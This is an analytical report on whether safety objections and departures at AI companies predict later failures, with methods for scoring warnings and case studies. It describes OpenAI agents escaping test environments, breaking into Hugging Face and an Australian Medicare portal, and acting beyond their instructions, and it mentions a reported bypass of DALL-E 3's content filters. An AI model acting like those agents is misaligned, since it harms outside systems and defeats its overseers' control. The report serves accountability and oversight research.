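# Whether safety disagreements inside AI companies predict later safety failures

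## The question and what it would take to answer it

Since late 2020, a number of researchers and managers have left the companies that build the most capable AI systems and said that their employer took too little care over safety. Some of those companies later had serious incidents. The best known came in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. (An agent is a program that works through a long task by itself.) Regulators, directors, journalists and people weighing a job offer now have a practical reason to ask whether safety disagreements inside an AI company predict later safety failures there.

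Some critics have no doubt that safety disagreements predict later failures. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI commentator Gary Marcus (2026) called for OpenAI to replace its management. He was responding to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which reported that two employees had emailed executives about weak monitoring of model tests. The newspaper does not say that either employee resigned. The larger claim, that the people who left had seen trouble coming, usually rests on listing departures one after another. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a narrative account of the industry, treats the departure of the group that founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic as connected to later resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*,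 he wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly once it neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. After the attack, he told The New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have had very bad security. His earlier statement, as Transformer quotes it, mentions neither hacking nor test environments, although the two statements together look like a prediction that came true.

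Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, takes the other side. Two senior executives left within days of each other in August 2026, and Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* reported him saying that OpenAI is so much in the spotlight that people scrutinise every departure. Fast-growing companies do lose staff constantly, often for reasons unrelated to safety. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) lists illness, closed projects and new opportunities among the causes of departures at OpenAI, alongside disagreements over safety. Infobae's *Renuncias de directivos en OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026) counted at least 14 senior people who had left OpenAI that year by early September, or between one and two a month.

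Incidents have become common too. The New York Times counts about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems hacked, tried to breach organisations or otherwise acted without instruction, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes by their own systems. With exits and incidents both this frequent, almost any incident will follow a recent exit.

### Who objects, and how

Frontier AI companies train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Each company trains models using very large amounts of data and computing power, tests them, and decides whether and how to release them.

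Safety staff do several jobs along that path. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue what people intend. Other staff test new models for dangerous abilities. At OpenAI, a Preparedness team took this on in 2023. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others watch what agents do during tests, or write the safety reports that accompany a release.

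Some safety work at AI companies concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Fortune (2024) describes OpenAI's "AGI safety" researchers as people developing techniques to keep a future system from causing catastrophe. A safety researcher who quits may therefore be worried about next month's product or about a system that is years away, and outsiders can't tell which from the job title. The best reason to think these employees' objections are informative is that they see test results before the public does. But companies also hire them to look for problems, so some of the problems they warn about will never happen.

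Objections tend to start inside the company, when an employee sends an email, speaks up in a meeting or uses a reporting channel, if there is one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that xAI has committed to letting staff report breaches of its safety framework anonymously. An employee whose managers don't act can go to the board or a safety committee. Occasionally the board itself acts against management. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding it. Transformer's account centres on allegations that Altman had misled directors, so it is not clear that the dismissal was about safety.

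Some employees make their disagreements public through open letters. In 2024 current and former employees of frontier companies, together with other researchers, signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its discussion of whistleblowers. The same report notes that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so a worried employee would have no offence to report. A much larger letter followed in July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Other staff leak information or talk to reporters without permission, as the OpenAI workers who spoke to The New York Times did.

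Employees who disagree may also resign, with or without publicly criticizing the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 without publicly blaming a dispute over safety. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned the same month and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon, the researcher in Nolan's report, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed some of what he said and kept their jobs, so counting only departures would have missed them.

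It is harder to tell whether a dismissal stems from a safety disagreement. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak adds that he had spent months warning colleagues that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents "think". If his account is right, the dismissal came out of a safety disagreement that was already months old, whereas on OpenAI's account it was a personnel matter involving people who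 also had concerns.

The months-long delay in Korbak's story is probably typical. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, external recipients over time, and that only 13% reported anonymously. Managers may therefore know of an objection long before the public hears it.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that departures predict failures can mean that departures precede failures more often than chance would explain (a statistical signal), that a warning came true (a correct diagnosis), or that losing the people who left helped cause the failure. People arguing about OpenAI switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

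Halden, an invented company, sells AI agents that manage its customers' databases. Mara, an engineer there, resigns in March, and in June one of the agents wipes a hospital's appointment records.

Suppose first that Mara resigned from Halden in protest because she thought its chatbot gave reckless medical advice. She was wrong about the chatbot, and her replacement does the job just as well. But at Halden and its competitors, tight deadlines lead to both more resignations and more accidents, and across the industry the resignations tend to come first. Resignations like Mara's therefore help predict accidents, even though her complaint was mistaken and her departure changed nothing.

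In another version of the story, Mara writes in her resignation letter that Halden's agents can delete records without a person's approval, and that sooner or later one will. In June one does, so her diagnosis was right. But people across the industry leave at much the same rate whether or not an accident is coming, so a count of departures shows no link to accidents. And because she had no authority over the agents' permissions, the records would have been deleted even if she had stayed.

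In the last version, Mara leaves to look after her father and says nothing about safety. She was the only person who read the agents' nightly logs, and nobody takes over the task. In May, an agent begins deleting test records and nobody notices. Her departure helps cause the accident, though she had predicted nothing. A count of departures and accidents across the industry would still show no pattern, because most employees who leave have colleagues who can do their work.

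The same distinctions apply to the real disputes. A regulator deciding which company to inspect could use a statistical link between departures and later failures even if the people leaving were confused about what was wrong. A board deciding what to fix needs their diagnosis to be correct. To show that the departures caused a failure, someone has to find out what work stopped. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever had led, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. A causal argument would have to show that some particular check lapsed anyway.

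Executives' explanations for the turnover also differ in what they imply about safety. Altman, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, attributed the exits to his "vibes" not fitting with traditional AI safety work. If so, people left over a difference in outlook, and their exits need not point to a specific defect. Commenting on a later exit in July 2026, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said, according to Gizmodo, that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. A rushed schedule could cause both resignations and failures, much as the deadlines do in Mara's first story. Gizmodo added that it had no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to ship products faster.

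### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Testing whether safety disagreements predict failures requires comparing warnings with what happened afterward. A warning is a hit if a failure of the kind it described follows within a stated period, and a false alarm if no such failure has become known by the end of that period. A miss is a failure that no known warning preceded. The base rate is how often failures occur in a given period, whether or not anyone warned of them. The likelihood ratio is how often warnings appear when a failure follows, divided by how often they appear when none does. A ratio of one means that a warning carries no information about whether a failure will follow.

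Suppose a man claims that his knee aches the evening before rain, and his daughter keeps a diary for 100 days. It rains on 20 of them, so the base rate is one day in five. The knee aches before 10 of the wet days (hits) but not before the other 10 (misses). It also aches before 20 of the 80 dry days (false alarms). An ache comes before half of the wet days and a quarter of the dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is two. After an ache, the chance of rain rises from one in five to one in three.

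Now suppose he moves to a town where it rains on 80 days in 100. His knee aches before 40 of the wet days and 5 of the 20 dry ones, so rain follows 40 of his 45 aches. The likelihood ratio is still two. His record looks impressive partly because rain is so common there, and someone who predicted rain every evening would have been right four times in five.

Safety incidents may be common at frontier AI companies in 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after the Hugging Face attack, too late to count as having foreseen it. In his resignation essay, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*, he called such incidents "typical of the industry". He meant this as an indictment, but it also implies that a general warning of some incident at some frontier company is now easy to make and nearly sure to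 come true. A warning that names the system, the weakness and a rough date deserves far more credit if it comes true. Some warnings cannot be scored at all. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and critics in the same article object that such claims cannot be verified or falsified.

False alarms are hard to identify because a company that heeds a warning may prevent the failure, which makes the warning look mistaken. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure from staff and outsiders has a remarkable record of changing what these companies do, partly because the companies fear losing talent. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised security concerns. If the model would have done harm, the researchers were right, even though no incident will confirm it.

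A failure may also happen without anyone outside the company hearing about it. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that AI companies have little legal obligation to disclose such incidents, and that outside researchers believe OpenAI knew about one group of escaped agents and never disclosed it. Any warning counted as a false alarm may therefore have to be reclassified if an undisclosed failure comes to light.

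### What research exists

Nobody appears to have systematically compared departures or internal objections at AI companies with those companies' later incidents. A limited search of preprints and the web, up to October 2026, found no such study.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* comes closest. It draws a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases to help design a whistleblower programme for AI. People mostly become notable whistleblowers because there was something to find, so the lists are unlikely to include an employee who warned of a disaster that never came. With so few false alarms, the sample can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. It is better evidence of how whistleblowers behave and what happens to them. Between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers.

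*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores companies on the safety policies they publish. It gives xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" based on the protections the company promises, though it notes that the company gives few details. The score does not show whether any employee has used those protections or what happened afterward.

The remaining evidence is journalism, company statements, essays and the testimony of people who left, all of which describe individual cases. Comparing a dated email with later events may show that an employee's diagnosis was correct, and a close investigation might establish that an unfilled post allowed a failure. Finding a statistical link between departures and failures also requires data on the months when nothing went wrong, whether or not anyone left, and reporters seldom have a reason to write about those months.

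## Deciding what counts as a warning and what counts as a failure

Someone who lists warnings and failures after learning how things turned out can make the list support almost any conclusion. They may count a vague complaint as a prediction because a later incident resembles it, and leave out complaints that no incident resembled. Researchers can avoid this by recording every warning and failure on the same form and setting the rules for matching them before looking for matches.

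### What to write down

The entry for a warning starts with the earliest provable date of the objection, which may be months before a newspaper reports it. The recorder then notes the person's access to the facts, because an engineer who ran the system and saw the problem knows more than a colleague who heard about it. The recorder also notes the form of the warning (an email to a manager, a ticket in a reporting system, an open letter, a resignation), which determines who had a chance to act on it.

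The stated reason should be in the person's own words from the time. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, several other former AI employees began to talk about their own resignations, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Those accounts may be honest, but they date from September 2026, so without an older document they can't count as warnings of anything that happened earlier.

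The recorder grades how specific a warning is by checking whether it names a system, a weakness in that system, and the harm that would follow. "This company doesn't take safety seriously" names none of these, while "Our coding agents can get out of the test environment, and one of them will break into somebody's website" names all three. The recorder also notes whether anyone wrote the warning down before the outcome, and who holds the copy.

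The record of each failure needs the dates when it happened, when the company learned of it, and when the public did. It also needs a severity rating, which can be rough. The lowest level covers incidents that affected nobody outside the company, the middle level covers those that affected outsiders without known lasting damage, and the highest covers those that did lasting harm to people. Finally, the record needs an explanation of how the failure happened and the name of whoever vouches for that explanation, which is often the company itself because it holds the logs.

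### Fixing the match in advance

A reasonable default is to match a failure to a warning if it happens within twelve months of the warning and at least two of the system, the weakness and the harm are the same. If the warning gives its own deadline, that replaces the twelve months. A warning that names fewer than two of the system, the weakness and the harm is too vague to score as a hit or a false alarm, but it can still be used to test whether objections in general tend to come before failures. If the evidence for a match is disputed, the case stays unresolved, and any total should be reported twice, once with unresolved cases as hits and once with them as false alarms.

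Twelve months is a convention, and someone could defend six or twenty-four. But the recorder has to choose the period before looking at outcomes, then repeat the count with other periods to see whether the result changes.

A looser rule can count departures as warnings even when they have nothing to do with safety. Suppose that any senior departure counts as a hit if any incident follows at the same company within six months. Infobae counted at least 14 senior departures from OpenAI between January and early September 2026. In April, one of OpenAI's agents put files on the public internet despite instructions to use only local ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An agent broke into an Australian government website in June, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. At about the end of September, OpenAI alerted the state of New South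 Wales to another hack, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Whatever day a person left during those months, at least one of these incidents followed within six months, so all 14 departures count as hits, whatever the reasons for them.

If incidents occur at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of at least one in a period of length *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At an average of one incident every three months, that chance is about 28% for a month, 86% for six months and 98% for a year. But if the particular kind of incident in the warning occurs on average once in five years, the chance for a year is only about 18%, so an incident of that kind within a year of the warning is much harder to explain as luck.

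### Shane Jones and the Taylor Swift images

In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, believed he had found a way around the safety filters on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft also used in its Designer tool. GeekWire reports that he told his managers on 1 December and that they sent him to the company's internal system for security incidents. He says staff there closed the case the same day because it did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, and suggested that he tell OpenAI. He did so on 9 December and says he heard nothing back. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He says his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted, and he deleted it.

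In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread across X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer to make such images of celebrities. On 30 January, Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general that this was the kind of abuse he had been concerned about.

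The completed form looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of warning | 1 December 2023 inside Microsoft; 14 December in public |
| Access | Tested the model himself; worked at Microsoft, not at OpenAI |
| Form | Internal report, report to OpenAI, open letter |
| Stated reason | DALL-E 3 was a public safety risk and should be withdrawn until fixed |
| System named | DALL-E 3 |
| Weakness named | A way around the content filters |
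| Harm named | "Disturbing, violent images" and damage to the mental health of vulnerable people |
| Documented beforehand | Yes, though the text of the open letter comes from his own copy |
| Failure happened | By late January 2024; when the images were made is unclear |
| Company learned | Within days of the images spreading, at the latest |
| Public learned | Late January 2024 |
| Severity | Top of the scale: sexual images of a real person without her consent, widely shared |
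| Mechanism | Disputed |

Jones's case is one of several entries that need judgment. Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024) describes his job as working on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, which sounds like close access. But he describes the discovery as independent research, and a skilled customer might have made it too. His position gave him a better view of what happened to safety reports. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) told Microsoft's board that he knew of no system for tracking such reports from start to finish. He added that, according to a senior leader for the image tool, reports sent to the Office of Responsible AI about that leader's products never reached the leader.

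The harms Jones named do not match the outcome well. In his December letter, he worried about children and about people affected by mass shootings, domestic violence and hate crimes, but he did not mention celebrities or sexual deepfakes. He did complain in detail about sexualised images of women, such as a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car after the prompt "car accident". But he made that complaint in an internal post of 14 February 2024, after the Swift images had spread. His examples were also pictures that the tool had sexualised without being asked, whereas the people on Telegram were trying to make pornography.

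Jones and the companies also disagree about whether his techniques worked. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that they "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI said much the same about its own systems. If the companies are right, the makers of the Swift images can't have used the weakness he reported. Jones replied that he had used the internal channel and that Microsoft had closed his report. That is a fair complaint about how Microsoft treated him, but it doesn't show that his techniques worked.

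It isn't certain that Designer produced the images. Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues* notes that Microsoft said it had found no evidence of this, although it then strengthened Designer's safeguards. Microsoft might have done so because it had found a flaw or as a precaution, so the change doesn't show whether Designer was the source. Jones called the images an example of the type of abuse he feared, but did not say that anyone had used his particular technique.

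The harm does not match the warning, so under the two-out-of-three rule the warning is a hit only if the images came from a tool built on DALL-E 3 and their makers exploited the weakness Jones had reported. Both points are disputed, so the case is recorded as unresolved. If new evidence made it a hit, the lead time would be about eight weeks from his first report. Someone who required only that a warning about harmful images be followed by harmful images would have recorded a hit immediately.

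Ilya Sutskever's exit from OpenAI in May 2024 counts as a departure, not a warning, because he named no system, weakness or harm. He had been among the directors who removed Sam Altman the previous November, and "What did Ilya see?" became a refrain among people who follow AI (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). But in his parting statement, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". OpenAI's agents misbehaved two years later, but that doesn't make his exit a hit, nor would it have been a false alarm if they had behaved perfectly.

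### The Medicare portal and late disclosure

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent on questions about medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, then read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

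The OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government health portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after searching through old test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it to the public on 24 September.

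A warning can count as a hit or a false alarm depending on whether the failure is dated by when it happened or when it was reported. Suppose an OpenAI employee wrote to her manager on 1 August 2025 that the company's agents would break into outside websites during tests. The breach happened within the following twelve months, so her warning counts as a hit. A recorder working from news reports would date the failure to 24 September 2026, after the twelve months had ended, and mark a false alarm. If she had instead written the same message on 1 August 2026, the recorder would credit her with predicting the breach less than eight weeks ahead, even though it had happened six weeks before she wrote.

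The date on which the company learned of the breach also matters. If she had spoken up on 20 August, the public might have thought a month later that she had predicted the breach, when she could simply have read the security team's notes. Revealing a concealed breach serves the public, but it shouldn't be counted as a prediction. Matching should therefore use the event date, as the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, does when it files the Medicare case under 18 June. The date of discovery can then be used to check what the person might already have known.

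The case also shows why severity ratings should be based on the damage done, not on how people react. Services Australia's staff marked the incident "low" in impact, while Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". The incident belongs in the middle of the scale above, because the agent entered somebody else's system but did no known lasting harm.

OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted the facts first. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had since learned to inform people "even with partial information". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

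The Medicare delay was not unusual. On 16 September OpenAI published six earlier incidents at once, including one from October 2025, eleven months before. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late. OpenAI conceded that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it had often waited to collect several cases into one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode only after the researchers published their findings.

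Publishing incidents in batches, as happened on 16 September, distorts any record that uses publication dates. OpenAI had discovered most of that batch's six incidents by early July, before two senior executives left in August, but the publication dates make all six appear to follow the exits within weeks. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so more old incidents may still surface. Since one known case had an eleven-month delay, a recorder should wait at least a year after the matching period ends before finally counting a warning as a false alarm.

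Faster disclosure makes it harder to compare warnings from different years. OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though cases involving other organisations can take longer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. It told New South Wales about the later hack within 48 hours. Australia plans to make reporting compulsory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The number of known failures will probably rise, even if the systems behave no worse. A warning from 2027 will then be more likely to be followed by a known failure than an identical one from 2024, so comparing the two directly would make the later critic look more accurate.

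### Why broken commitments go in their own column

OpenAI once pledged 20% of its existing computing power to its Superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Suppose a member of the team had complained that the computing power was not arriving. Anyone with access to the company's usage records could have checked the complaint immediately. Even if it was true, it should not be scored as a successful prediction, because it described something that was already happening.

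A company can also break a promise without harming anyone, or cause a disaster while keeping all its promises. Counting broken promises as safety failures would penalise companies for promising more, since a company with no safety commitments has none to break. It could also count one event twice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, so a critic might ask whether the slow notice to Australia broke a commitment. Either way, the agent's entry into the portal counts as one failure.

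Recording broken commitments and harmful incidents in separate columns also lets researchers test whether companies that break their commitments go on to have more harmful incidents. Counting each broken commitment as a failure would produce that link automatically. For the same reason, open changes to a safety policy should not count as failures.

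## Objections that the public never sees

Any public list of warnings leaves out the objections that stayed inside a company and those that employees decided not to make. How much this distorts the evidence depends on which ones are missing. Suppose outsiders hear of one warning in ten, whether or not a failure follows. Warnings then look ten times rarer before both failures and uneventful periods, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. Misses increase, because failures that somebody did foresee seem to have come without warning. There are also fewer cases to study, so any estimate is less certain.

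The share of known warnings that came true will be misleading if some kinds of warnings are more likely to stay hidden than others. If the companies with the worst problems work hardest to keep staff quiet, a disproportionate share of the missing warnings will be ones that came true, and employees will seem worse at judging danger than they are. Employees will seem better at it than they are if people speak up mainly after something has gone wrong, because the missing warnings will then be mostly false alarms.

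### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn in instalments. Once an instalment has "vested", it normally belongs to the employee. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them from ever criticising the company or telling anyone that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity. Under company documents that Vox published a few days later, leavers had 60 days to sign a release or forfeit their stake. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from company-run sales, their main chance to cash in their equity.

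Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April after losing confidence in the company, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece arguing for stronger legal protection. Few people can risk that much money to keep the right to criticise a former employer, and those who signed could not explain why they were silent.

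OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on incorporation papers giving the company the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the clause also bound OpenAI.

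A polite farewell from before the release is weak evidence of what the person thought. Ilya Sutskever's friendly parting statement, made the week before, may have been entirely sincere, but researchers can't treat it as evidence that he had no complaint. The release also makes it harder to compare periods. If former staff criticised OpenAI more after May 2024 than before, part of the increase may be due to their new freedom to speak.

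Ordinary confidentiality terms still applied after the release, and they filter warnings differently, by blocking specific ones and letting vague ones through. A former employee can say "I no longer trust this company's leadership" without revealing a secret, but describing a particular hole in a particular test environment may well reveal one. Only specific warnings can be scored as hits or false alarms, so this filtering may partly explain why so many public resignation statements are impossible to check.

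### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, was partly a response to these agreements. Its 13 signatories were current and former staff, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and two other former OpenAI researchers, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

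The signatories argued that companies had, in a passage that NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes, "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Staff, including former staff, should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
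3. Companies should support open criticism, letting staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public while protecting trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth goes furthest, because somebody has to decide when the other channels have failed. An employee who misjudges this could expose company information that would help attackers or competitors, but a company given the decision can always say that the internal process is still running. OpenAI replied at the time that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate.

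The letter's signatories named no particular system or weakness, so it can't be counted as a correct prediction or a false alarm. They asked for conditions in which people could safely give more specific warnings.

### What whistleblower law protects

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identified the same gap in 2025, noting that a dangerous act may break a company's own safety policy without breaking any law.

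California has since closed part of that gap. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Violating the framework can now break the law, and employees covered by SB 53 can report violations with protection against retaliation. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues object that this threshold is too high. An engineer who foresaw agents breaking into another company's servers might struggle to show that the damage would reach it. SB 53's new protections also cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on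 older, more general law.

Reports under SB 53 go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company, so most will never reach the public. But the law requires the attorney general to publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. Those totals could roughly show, for the first time, how many warnings outsiders have been missing, but probably not how many came true.

The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers former as well as current staff, and employers can't make them waive its protections. A report must still concern a breach of the law, but the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. The directive works through the national laws of member states and will probably help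 staff in Paris or Dublin more than staff in San Francisco.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would go further than SB 53. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover contractors and former staff. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after 180 days without a decision, sue in federal court. A successful claimant would get their job back and twice their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

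The bill would also make it easier to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that her objections were unrelated to the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee in her position may have trouble proving her case in court. The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. An employee would have to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

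Even so, the bill would not protect many of the disclosures that make up the public record. It covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people at the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to journalists or independent safety organisations.

By December 2026 the bill had not become law. Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five other senators from both parties on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley also tried in late September to pass the Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,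 Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill at the start of December. A new Congress meets in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce anything that hasn't passed by then.

California's protections may also change. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. According to Lau and colleagues, one of the proposal's sponsors has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

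### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety staff around 1 October 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

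All three researchers had openly criticised OpenAI or the wider industry while working at the company. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary critical of the company by the blogger thezvi, quotes Korbak writing that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Wang had publicly supported the July letter calling for tools to slow AI development.

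The three give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.

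On 8 October, the fired researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source of an article in The Information, which reported that the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, could make it harder to monitor. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* adds that they said Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let its researchers keep talking to outside experts, and to set clear rules for such contacts.

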